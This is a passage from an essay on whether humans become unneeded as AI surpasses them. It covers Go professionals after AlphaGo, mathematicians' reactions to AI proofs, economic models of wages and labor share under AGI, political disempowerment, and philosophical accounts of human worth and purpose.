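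Lee's reason for retiring is close to what Bratton's theory predicts. After AlphaGo, he could no longer be the best at Go, although he still had a job because professionals went on playing one another. In this report's terms, he quit because humans had lost their supremacy, even though they were still indispensable to human tournaments.

Most of his colleagues stayed, and *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured what happened to their play. The researchers collected more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo, a program stronger than any human, simulate 10,000 ways the game might go. They compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the move KataGo preferred,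 and rated a move as better when the difference was smaller.

For 66 years the quality of human Go play hardly changed. It rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its match and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in earlier records. That move had been coming later and later, because the growing number of recorded games made it harder to play something new, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier.

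New moves also became almost as good as familiar ones. Before AlphaGo, a new move scored on average 0.61 points lower than a familiar one on the index that Shin and colleagues used. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09.

Memorizing the machine's moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. Shin and colleagues set aside the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that no one has seen before, so players could not have memorized the answer. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move the program would not have made.

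The study compares one period with another, so something else that changed in 2016 could explain the improvement, though it is hard to think what else would have ended 66 years of stagnation so abruptly. It also doesn't record how players felt, and a player could improve every year and still be miserable. But it does show that losing supremacy didn't make the profession as a whole give up or play worse, the way traumatized people might be expected to.

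The result also has a less cheerful side, because Shin and colleagues used a program to judge how well people played. Before 2016, strong human players were the best available judges of a Go move. Programs are now better judges, so humans have lost their place as the standard in Go as well as their supremacy. Players seem to have coped by learning from the programs.

### Mathematicians in 2026

In mathematics the change came much faster. By July 2026, Kirwin Hampshire, an aspiring mathematician, was in despair after AI systems had found counterexamples to several long-standing conjectures. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire (2026) wrote of "a profound spiritual crisis" and of screaming internally for days. He found little comfort in the idea that people could still appraise, teach and enjoy the machines' theorems, because universities pay mathematicians to prove things. He thought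 universities might at best keep a few established mathematicians, and that he would have to do his own mathematics in the evenings.

On October 1, 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote that he was "extremely excited" about the future of mathematics and that many of his colleagues seemed upset. He had as much reason as anyone to be upset. He had worked for years on a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check, and his previous blog post was titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it". Four days later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described a profession responding with "grief, anger, and a desperate search for fresh ideas". The next day, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers.

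The mathematician Sarah Hart expressed more irritation than grief. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026), she granted that within a few months AI had become better at proving theorems than almost all humans. She suspected that technology companies had chosen mathematics because people regard it as the ultimate intellectual challenge, so success would attract investors and discourage regulation. She also pointed out that weavers and blacksmiths had faced this before mathematicians did, and that professional translators were probably feeling sombre too.

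In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Kit Yates wrote that the announcement of the AI proof sent shivers down his spine. He had known of the problem since school, and he compared its solution to waking up to find that a mountain outside his bedroom window had vanished, and that the other landmarks might soon go too. He also thought that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest of mental endeavors, which is a different kind of loss from the vanished mountain. A human proof would also have removed the mountain, but it would not have threatened the other landmarks, and that threat seems to be what disoriented him.

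Terence Tao had spoken of loss a month before the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that mathematics was moving into an industrial era, and that there had been "something romantic" about the heroic age, when Andrew Wiles could work alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Tao said that exciting things were now possible "but some things are being lost". His remedy, which he had proposed in a lecture that summer, was for mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about digesting proofs, which means explaining them, checking them and eventually finding the right proof to replace the first one.

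Buzzard was excited, but he said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede base their argument on this point in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that many mathematicians are "deeply unhappy" about results that ought to be a cause for celebration. They argue that a computer certificate doesn't qualify as a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight.

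Bratton would probably call that denial, but mathematicians made the same complaint in 1976, when a computer helped prove that four colors are enough for any map by checking far more cases than a person could. De Toffoli and Duede therefore didn't make up their requirement just to exclude machines. Their argument doesn't make the theorem less true or the certificate less reliable, so it can't show that humans are still better at proving theorems. It does identify something that people wanted from mathematics and haven't yet received from the Riemann proof.

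These reactions are evidence of distress, severe in Hampshire's case. But the mathematicians have different concerns, and several of these would remain even if nobody cared about humanity's rank. Hampshire would still need a salary, and Buzzard would still want to know why the theorem is true. The people quoted also may not be representative, since they either chose to write or were chosen by journalists. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff of MIT saw this problem and surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). They thought the public had heard enough from Fields medalists, AI companies and established professors, while people at the start of their careers had the most at stake. They asked separately about jobs, each person's own research and the long-term health of the field, which is the right way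 to find out what people fear losing.

### Whether people go through stages of grief

Buzzard, like Bratton, used Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), the post describing his upset colleagues, he wrote that the first four stages were all "very well-represented" among mathematicians. He thought this perhaps supported the idea that many of them were grieving for something they loved, though he expected some to insist that what they felt was not grief.

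Kübler-Ross developed her stages from interviews with people who were dying, and others later applied them widely to people who had lost someone. In the best-known test, *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief* (2007), Paul Maciejewski and colleagues followed 233 bereaved people in Connecticut for up to two years after a death. They tested a version of the theory in which disbelief comes first, followed by yearning, anger, depression and acceptance. Acceptance was the most common response at every point, even in the early months. The most common painful feeling was yearning, which isn't one of Kübler-Ross's five stages.

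The theory correctly predicted the order in which the feelings reached their own peaks. But a feeling can peak at five months and still be much weaker than another throughout, so the order is little help in guessing what a particular mourner feels. Most of the deaths were also from natural causes, which people may find easier to accept than a sudden or violent death.

Reactions to AI fit the stages even less well. Hampshire was in despair in July, and in December De Toffoli and Duede disputed whether the machines had produced proofs at all. In Bratton's scheme, that would put depression five months before denial. Because these are different people, this doesn't refute an order within each person's mind. To test that, researchers would have to question the same mathematicians repeatedly, as Maciejewski and colleagues did with bereaved people. Buzzard reported that several reactions were present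 at once, as one would expect if people simply disagreed.

The shortage of acceptance in Buzzard's account is also odd if mathematicians are mourning in the usual way, because bereaved people reported acceptance most. One possible explanation is that mathematicians who have accepted the change are using AI and don't complain to Buzzard. Another is that the bereaved have already suffered their loss, whereas mathematicians don't yet know how much they will lose. Mathematics departments can still influence that by deciding whom to hire, what to teach and which proofs to reward, so what looks like the bargaining stage of grief may be an ordinary negotiation.

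## Whether outperformed humans become unneeded in work and politics

People can be outperformed by machines and still be indispensable. Hampshire feared that universities would stop paying him to prove theorems once machines proved them better, but that doesn't follow. A surgeon who types faster than her receptionist still employs one, because she could spend the typing time operating. Economists can say fairly exactly what else would have to happen before people were no longer needed.

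### How a worse worker keeps a job

The receptionist is worse than the surgeon at both typing and surgery, but her disadvantage is much smaller at typing, so economists say she has a comparative advantage in it. The British economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain how a country that makes everything less efficiently than its neighbor can still profit from trading with it. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

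Suppose a law office has one AI system that can run ten hours a day. In an hour, it can check 20 contracts or write 10 letters. A clerk can check one contract or write two letters an hour, so the machine is far better at both. The office earns $10 for each contract and has to send 20 letters a day. If the machine writes them, it needs two hours, in which it could have checked 40 contracts worth $400. If the clerk writes them, she needs ten hours, and the machine can spend the whole day on contracts. Each hour she works lets the office earn another $40, so the office gains by hiring her for any wage below $40 an hour.

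*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) used comparative advantage to answer people in the AI industry who were certain that their technology would put many others out of work. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, later complained that readers had missed a condition. He had said only that people might always have good jobs, and that one thing that could protect them was a limit that applies to AI but not to humans, such as a shortage of computing or restrictions on the energy or land that data centers may use.

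### How cheap computing lowers the wage

The clerk writes as many letters in an hour as the machine writes in 12 minutes. Using the machine to check contracts brings in $200 an hour, so 12 minutes of its time are worth $40. No employer would pay the clerk more than $40 an hour for letters the machine could write equally well. In general, a wage can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

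Now suppose that many new data centers open, and the office can rent as much machine time as it likes for $20 an hour. Twelve minutes now cost $4, so the clerk can't earn more than $4 an hour. If the price falls tenfold again, she can't earn more than 40 cents. Her comparative advantage has not changed, since she is still a fifth as fast as the machine at letters and a twentieth as fast at contracts. Better software has the same effect as cheaper computers. If the machine did both jobs ten times as fast for the same rent, an hour of her work would replace little more than a minute of machine time.

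Whether this makes her poor depends on what else gets cheaper. If everything she buys also fell to a tenth of its price, $4 would buy what $40 used to. But cheap computing doesn't create land, so her rent might stay the same, and it could rise if data centers needed the same land and electricity as she did.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which are still kept for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. It argues that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage does not determine who receives the gains. Both criticisms are correct. Comparative advantage shows that a worse worker may still have useful work, but people also need to earn a living from that work.

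### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what such a ceiling on wages would do to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit, that doubling all the work doubles output, and that competition makes employers pay for labor and computing exactly what each adds to output.

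Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if the amount of that work increases or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and policing. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps his own field, academic economics, as examples.

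Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. Machines would take on even the essential jobs in which Ricardo's theory might suggest people would specialize. If only people grew food, for example, machines would produce more and more of everything else while the population could grow only so much food. Food would become more valuable until it was worth spending a great deal of computing to grow it. Supplementary work might stay with people permanently, because more of it isn't worth the computing.

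Once machines do some of every kind of work, Restrepo's equation for output becomes very simple:

Output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the computing that machines supply, H is the computing it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, labor and computing might be multiplied, so the economy would produce nothing without both. In the new equation they are added, so if everyone stopped working, the economy would lose only the output from H.

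Workers earn A for each unit of computing needed to replace them, so their pay stops growing while the economy keeps growing. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing and each unit earns $1, workers earn $100 in total, however much computing machines supply. Their share of all income is half when machines also supply 100 units, a tenth when machines supply 900, and a hundredth when machines supply 9,900. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate it, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

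Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers perform about 10^21 and might eventually perform 10^54. On these figures, eight billion brains still do at least 80,000 times as much computing as all the computers. If computers reached 10^54, though, human brains would do less than one part in 10^26 of the total, and labor's share of income would be practically zero.

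Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could produce more there than they added to the new economy, a competitive market would already have moved them there. He admits that the argument weakens if the zone needs land or energy that the rest of the economy also uses. The result also applies only to workers' total earnings, so individuals can still lose badly. A worker who does the last essential task that machines can't do earns a premium for a scarce skill, but loses it once machines can do the task.

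In Restrepo's model, people keep their wages, but the economy no longer needs them. "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," he writes, and he worries about what this would do to people's sense of purpose, which is a separate problem from their income. He nearly assumes at the start that people won't be needed, since he assumes that computing can do all work and is unlimited. His results about pay are less obvious. His assumptions also don't require machines to be more intelligent than people, because machines that only match workers can replace them if there are enough copies.

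### Work that only people can do

In *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing can replace everything. They give the example of athletes, whom people watch because they are human and have to struggle. Restrepo had anticipated this kind of objection, asking whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better medical system because it lacked "the human touch". His question is persuasive about diagnosis, where people want the child to get well, but people don't watch a footrace to find out how quickly something can cover 100 meters. Professional Go tournaments continued after AlphaGo for much the same reason.

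*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows what a single exception could do. It supposes that output depends on cognitive work, C, and physical work, P, in the form

Output = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where β is a number between 0 and 1. In an economy like this, the share of income that goes to physical work is always β. If β is 0.2 and machines can never do some essential part of the physical work, workers receive a fifth of all income, however much computing there is. Their wages then rise with the economy, because a fifth of a growing total also grows.

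The same mathematics would apply to services that people want from other people. If customers always spent a tenth of their income on human teachers, nurses and musicians, those workers would always receive a tenth of income. Thompson and colleagues point out that richer people spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment. How much that helps workers depends on whether customers insist on humans. They might insist on a human singer but not care whether a human reads their X-ray. Even if people kept paying for human performers, most of the money might go to a few stars, as it often does now.

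Thompson and colleagues also note that the economy could keep growing without this work. People would then be needed for sport but not for the economy, and most people mean much more than that when they say the world needs them.

Another objection is that rare minerals might hold back growth however much computing there is. Cheaper chips also may not keep driving wages down, because the price of ordinary microprocessors of a given quality fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. But Thompson and colleagues also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. Better algorithms can lower the ceiling on wages too, so slower progress in chips would probably only delay the result.

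They are least convinced by Restrepo's reassurance that workers will gain. He compares an economy with AGI to one with no computing at all, but today's workers already earn more because they use computers. A move from partial to full automation might leave them worse off. They cite research showing that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job.

### A smaller share and a smaller wage

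Average pay can rise while labor's share of income falls, a distinction that people who worry about these models sometimes miss. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labor's share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The paper estimates that more automation would cut the share further but raise the average wage, though automation might also increase inequality and reduce pay in some industries.

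According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on wages and on labor's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and AI when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, more AI reduces labor's share, but wages fall only if it is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of a larger total and are better off. The elasticity might rise as machines learn to do more of what people do, so wages that have grown alongside AI for years could still start to fall.

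The wage matters more to somebody paying a mortgage, but power depends more on people's share of all income. People who receive a hundredth of that income can't buy much influence over the rest, even if they live comfortably.

### What happened to jobs by late 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no such gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

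These figures are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of it emerged before generative AI, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But other research is consistent with the slowdown in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, though total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing them faster.

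Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is partly compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and manages a shop instead is missing from programming payrolls but isn't unemployed. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that AI had already shut a whole generation out of work.

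Layoffs were also modest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, adds that the layoff total covers the period since May 2023 and that only about 1,200 of the cuts came in October 2026. Neither number cleanly measures AI's effect, because companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily take one.

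The effect may be small partly because companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for economic downturns, as Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found in research reported in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reports that the bank expected employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year. Skeptics quoted there think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, some workers may keep their jobs for a while after their employers stop needing them.

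This evidence can't show what would happen with machines that do nearly everything, because it comes from systems that still need a good deal of human help, in firms that have barely reorganized around them. The pessimistic models also predict good years at first. In one version of Restrepo's transition, where a shortage of computing slows automation, total wages rise throughout. In another model, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses as an illustration, wages rise for a time and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Horses had a similar history. Railways created more work for them, hauling goods to and from stations, until trucks took that work away. Both optimists and pessimists should therefore have expected healthy employment in 2026.

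### Losing influence along with usefulness

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with power than with pay. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. A café sells coffee to its customers because they have money, which most of them earn by doing useful work. A government needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

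Kulveit and colleagues think that if machines did this work, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken with it. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose little by neglecting everyone else. Automated police would not refuse orders, and strikes would have little effect if nobody needed people's labor. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice and for writing and carrying out laws. This could happen without any machine rebelling, because companies and governments that kept using slower and more expensive humans would lose to competitors that didn't.

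They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. They think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction, but that claim needs a further argument. Their claim that people would lose influence depends on people no longer being needed. Discovering that machines are more intelligent would not establish it if people were still needed for the work.

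Their best evidence comes from rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil and need little from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments become more independent of the public and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. Most Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote out their government, which makes the country a good example of relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Income that doesn't depend on citizens may be much less dangerous where citizens already have firm control of the government.

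Being needed has also never guaranteed influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no vote and no legal rights. People can have influence without being productive, because they hold rights and votes as citizens. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes and hesitate to cut their pensions. The law protects the property of a millionaire who is too disabled to work just as it protects a bricklayer's.

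Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in countries that still need nearly everyone else. The officials who pay pensions and the soldiers who obey elected governments are human, and they expect to grow old themselves. No state has yet been able to do without all of its citizens at once, so neither pensioners nor oil states are a close precedent. The lack of precedent is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it also makes the prediction more speculative than the step-by-step argument makes it seem.

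### Who would own the machines

The comparison with horses omits the fact that people can own the capital that replaces their labor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if wages disappeared, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that even if AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to humans. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely.

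But few people own much capital, so the notes predict that power will become concentrated among investors, executives and officials. They put the chance of everyone losing control of well-behaved AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or of a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. These odds are a rough personal guess, but the argument behind them is stronger. It is hard to see why the few people in charge of the leading companies and governments would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially with honest AI advisers warning them. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the shareholders of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power. Byrne's remark that "they" and not "we" make the decisions fits this future better than talk of humanity's irrelevance does, though the difference may not matter much to people without shares,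 who could lack influence either way.

Public payments would help with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that supports its citizens has economic power over them, whereas one funded by their taxes needs their cooperation. People whose work has no value can't fall back on a wage if they lose a benefit or an investment, so they depend entirely on the state to keep respecting their property and claims.

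In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do, and may organize, regulate or revolt long before it can do everything. This is a fair criticism of a scenario that depends on decades of passivity, since a forecast should account for resistance even if it doesn't always succeed.

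*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests waiting, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has started, and better AI could help solve it. *Position* instead recommends taxing AI early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Waiting brings better information, but people may lose the power to act on it, since a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. Employment figures from 2026 suggest that most workers still have that power.

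## Whether human worth and purpose depend on superior intelligence

People who say that AI will make humans irrelevant often confuse moral worth, which is about whether it matters what happens to someone, with purpose, which is about whether there is any point in what they do. Someone can have either without the other. A retired bricklayer does no work that an employer needs and may wonder how to spend his days, but hardly anyone concludes that his life matters less than it did. A prisoner in a labor camp may do work that his country badly needs while the guards treat his life as worthless.

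### From intelligence to worth

Anyone who thinks that smarter machines would make people matter less needs an argument something like this:

1. Humans have moral worth only because they are the most intelligent beings there are.
2. Machines are now more intelligent than humans.
3. Humans have therefore lost their moral worth.

The second premise is still doubtful, since people remain better than machines at some kinds of thinking, but it may become true. If it does, the argument depends on the first premise, which few people would state openly. If that premise applies to individuals, only the cleverest person alive matters. If it applies to the whole species, a person of ordinary intelligence has worth because of the intelligence of people like Newton, and it is hard to see why belonging to the same species as Newton should give anyone worth.

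Still, people rely on something like this premise when they defend how they treat animals. If a farmer thinks he may keep a pig in a crate because it is less intelligent than he is, his principle would also allow something more intelligent to treat him that way. He could avoid this by appealing to a threshold instead of a ranking. If worth requires a certain level of reasoning, humans stay above that level however intelligent machines become, just as a driver keeps her license when a better driver passes the test.

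In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that a thing has a price if something equivalent can take its place, and a dignity if nothing can. He thought that rational agents have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral principles. This doesn't take great intelligence, since most people can see what is wrong with making a promise they intend to break. In 1755, Kant had speculated that the inhabitants of the outer planets might be intelligent enough to look on a Newton as people look on an ape. In a private note about ten years later, he admitted that he had once despised people who knew nothing, and said that Rousseau had set him right.

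Other philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. On this view, more intelligent machines wouldn't lower people's moral status, because people would still feel pleasure and pain. The view covers babies and people with severe dementia, who are hard for Kant's theory to accommodate. It also covers pigs, so a farmer who uses it to defend his own worth against intelligent machines must reconsider keeping pigs in crates.

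The Catholic Church gives a third account in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence. The note says that people have worth because God created them in his own image, not because of their skills, achievements or success, and so an unborn child, an unconscious person and a suffering old person all have it in full. It warns that people who treat human and machine intelligence as nearly equivalent may come to value one another for the work they can do.

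The same note calls intelligence an essential part of how humans resemble God, but Catholic theology has long held that humans are not the most intelligent creatures. Thomas Aquinas taught that angels have better intellects than people and are, in that respect, more perfect images of God, yet he did not conclude that people were worthless. On his view, humans never had the supremacy in intelligence that machines are supposed to take away.

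Pope Leo XIV took up the question of human worth in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. At the launch, he said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements" and find the truth of their lives in relationships, as reported in USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

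None of the three accounts makes worth depend on being the most intelligent, though people who accept one may reject another. Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept the Catholic explanation of worth, and a Catholic may think Bentham left out the most important thing about people. Bentham's theory requires people to give up things they want for the sake of animals, so it doesn't fit very well with the explanation a cynic might give, that humans naturally invent theories that protect humans.

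### If machines qualify too

On Kant's account, a machine that truly governed itself by moral principles would have dignity, so nobody could rightly own it or treat it merely as equipment. People would have new duties, some of them expensive, but they would have as much dignity as before, because one being's dignity does not reduce another's.

If sentience is what counts, people could lose more. Bratton has imagined 80 billion machine minds living beside 8 billion human ones. If all of them could suffer, human interests would be a small part of what a fair government had to consider. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more happiness from everything than anyone else does that maximizing total happiness would mean giving it everything. A machine might be like that. Each person's pain would still count as much as before, but people might end up with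 very little. Nozick meant this as an objection to maximizing total happiness, and it is a good one. The monster's claim comes from how much it feels, so a machine that reasoned brilliantly but felt nothing would have no such claim.

The Vatican describes AI as "a tool, not a person". It holds that only humans are moral agents and that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. It hedges once, saying that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. Even if a machine could do so, people would keep their dignity on this account, because God gives it to them whether or not anything else has it. The danger in this view is that someone who is sure in advance that no machine can be a person would overlook one that did deserve moral concern.

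### Ashamed of being born

People can accept that they have full moral worth and still feel inferior. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame", after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire for humans. Sylla explains in *Traumatology and Technology* that people measure themselves against their increasingly perfect products and become ashamed that they were born and not made. They even envy products for being interchangeable. The owner of a broken lamp can buy an identical one, but nobody can replace a person that way, so having no equivalent, which Kant thought gave people dignity, begins to look like a defect.

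Anders believed people respond by trying to become like machines, or at least to look as perfect. He saw signs of this in makeup, the obsession with photography and reactions to automated labor. The evidence is weak, since people painted their faces for thousands of years before factories existed. He also thought hardly anyone notices this, and that the shame belongs to humanity as such rather than to particular individuals. This makes his theory as hard to test as Freud's, because people's reports that they feel no shame would not refute it.

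Anders identifies the mistake of judging a person by the standard for a product. A weightlifter is not ashamed in front of a forklift, because she doesn't lift weights to get them off the floor, and the forklift can't give her what she goes to the gym for. A warehouse porter who lifts for a living has more to worry about, because the forklift can replace what the porter produces.

### Redundancy and games

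In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI development went well. He imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, the loss of paid work, from deep redundancy, in which machines can do almost anything better than people can, including what people do for themselves. A person who has only lost her job can still run to keep fit and study to learn Italian. In deep redundancy, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and a machine could put Italian directly into her brain.

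For shallow redundancy, Bostrom recommends a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, nature, the arts and conversation. For deep redundancy, he suggests that lives might contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for a lack of meaning. AI could also set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose", and people could find meaning in loving what is good without having to produce it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against missing meaning, so nobody can tell whether the pleasure would be enough.

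In *Automation and Utopia*, the legal philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. But he thinks that automating the rest of life undermines achievement, distracts and manipulates people, and makes the world harder to understand. As a remedy, he proposes that people spend their time inventing and playing games and exploring virtual worlds.

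Danaher's book opens by claiming that human obsolescence is imminent. He told Luke Robert Mason, in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, that he didn't mean people would become extinct or irrelevant, only that "their activities will be less significant". But if an activity is significant because a great deal depends on it, he is describing at least partial irrelevance.

Games are a sensible place to look for purpose, because players already accept that their goals are useless. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could already carry the ball to the hole, so a machine that can put it there doesn't make golf pointless. People also care intensely about games. According to Kirkus Reviews, Bostrom observes that more people cheer a soccer goal than the eradication of a disease. But cheering measures excitement rather than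 purpose, and a doctor who had helped to eradicate a disease might not want to trade lives with the player who scored.

### A theorem that a machine could prove in an hour

If a mathematician spends three years proving a theorem that a machine could have proved in an hour, whether she has wasted that time depends on what she wanted from the theorem. The scenario is plausible. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician who would have recommended an AI-generated proof to one of the field's best journals predicted that people will find it very hard to compete with AI at solving problems.

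If she only wanted somebody to know whether the theorem was true, she has wasted her time. If engineers needed the answer to make an aircraft safe, she should have asked the machine on the first day. But knowing whether a theorem is true is often only a small part of what mathematicians want. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that almost nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was false. Computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases, and mathematicians had spent a century working out what would follow if it were true. Pagel thinks the proof probably contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are in its 17 million lines of code.

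*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives an older example. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois explained why by relating the problem to symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. If the machine's proof is like Abel's and the mathematician's is like Galois's, she has contributed something the machine did not.

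This may not protect her for long. Klainerman doubts that machines can invent concepts as Galois did, and asks what quantity a machine would have to optimize to discover calculus. But natural selection favored only survival and reproduction, and it produced people who discovered calculus. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and notes that it should then also become considerably better at explaining proofs. If the machine could produce both the theorem and a beautiful explanation of it within the hour, she would not be needed for either. Somebody would still have to understand the theorem, but reading a good explanation would take less than three years.

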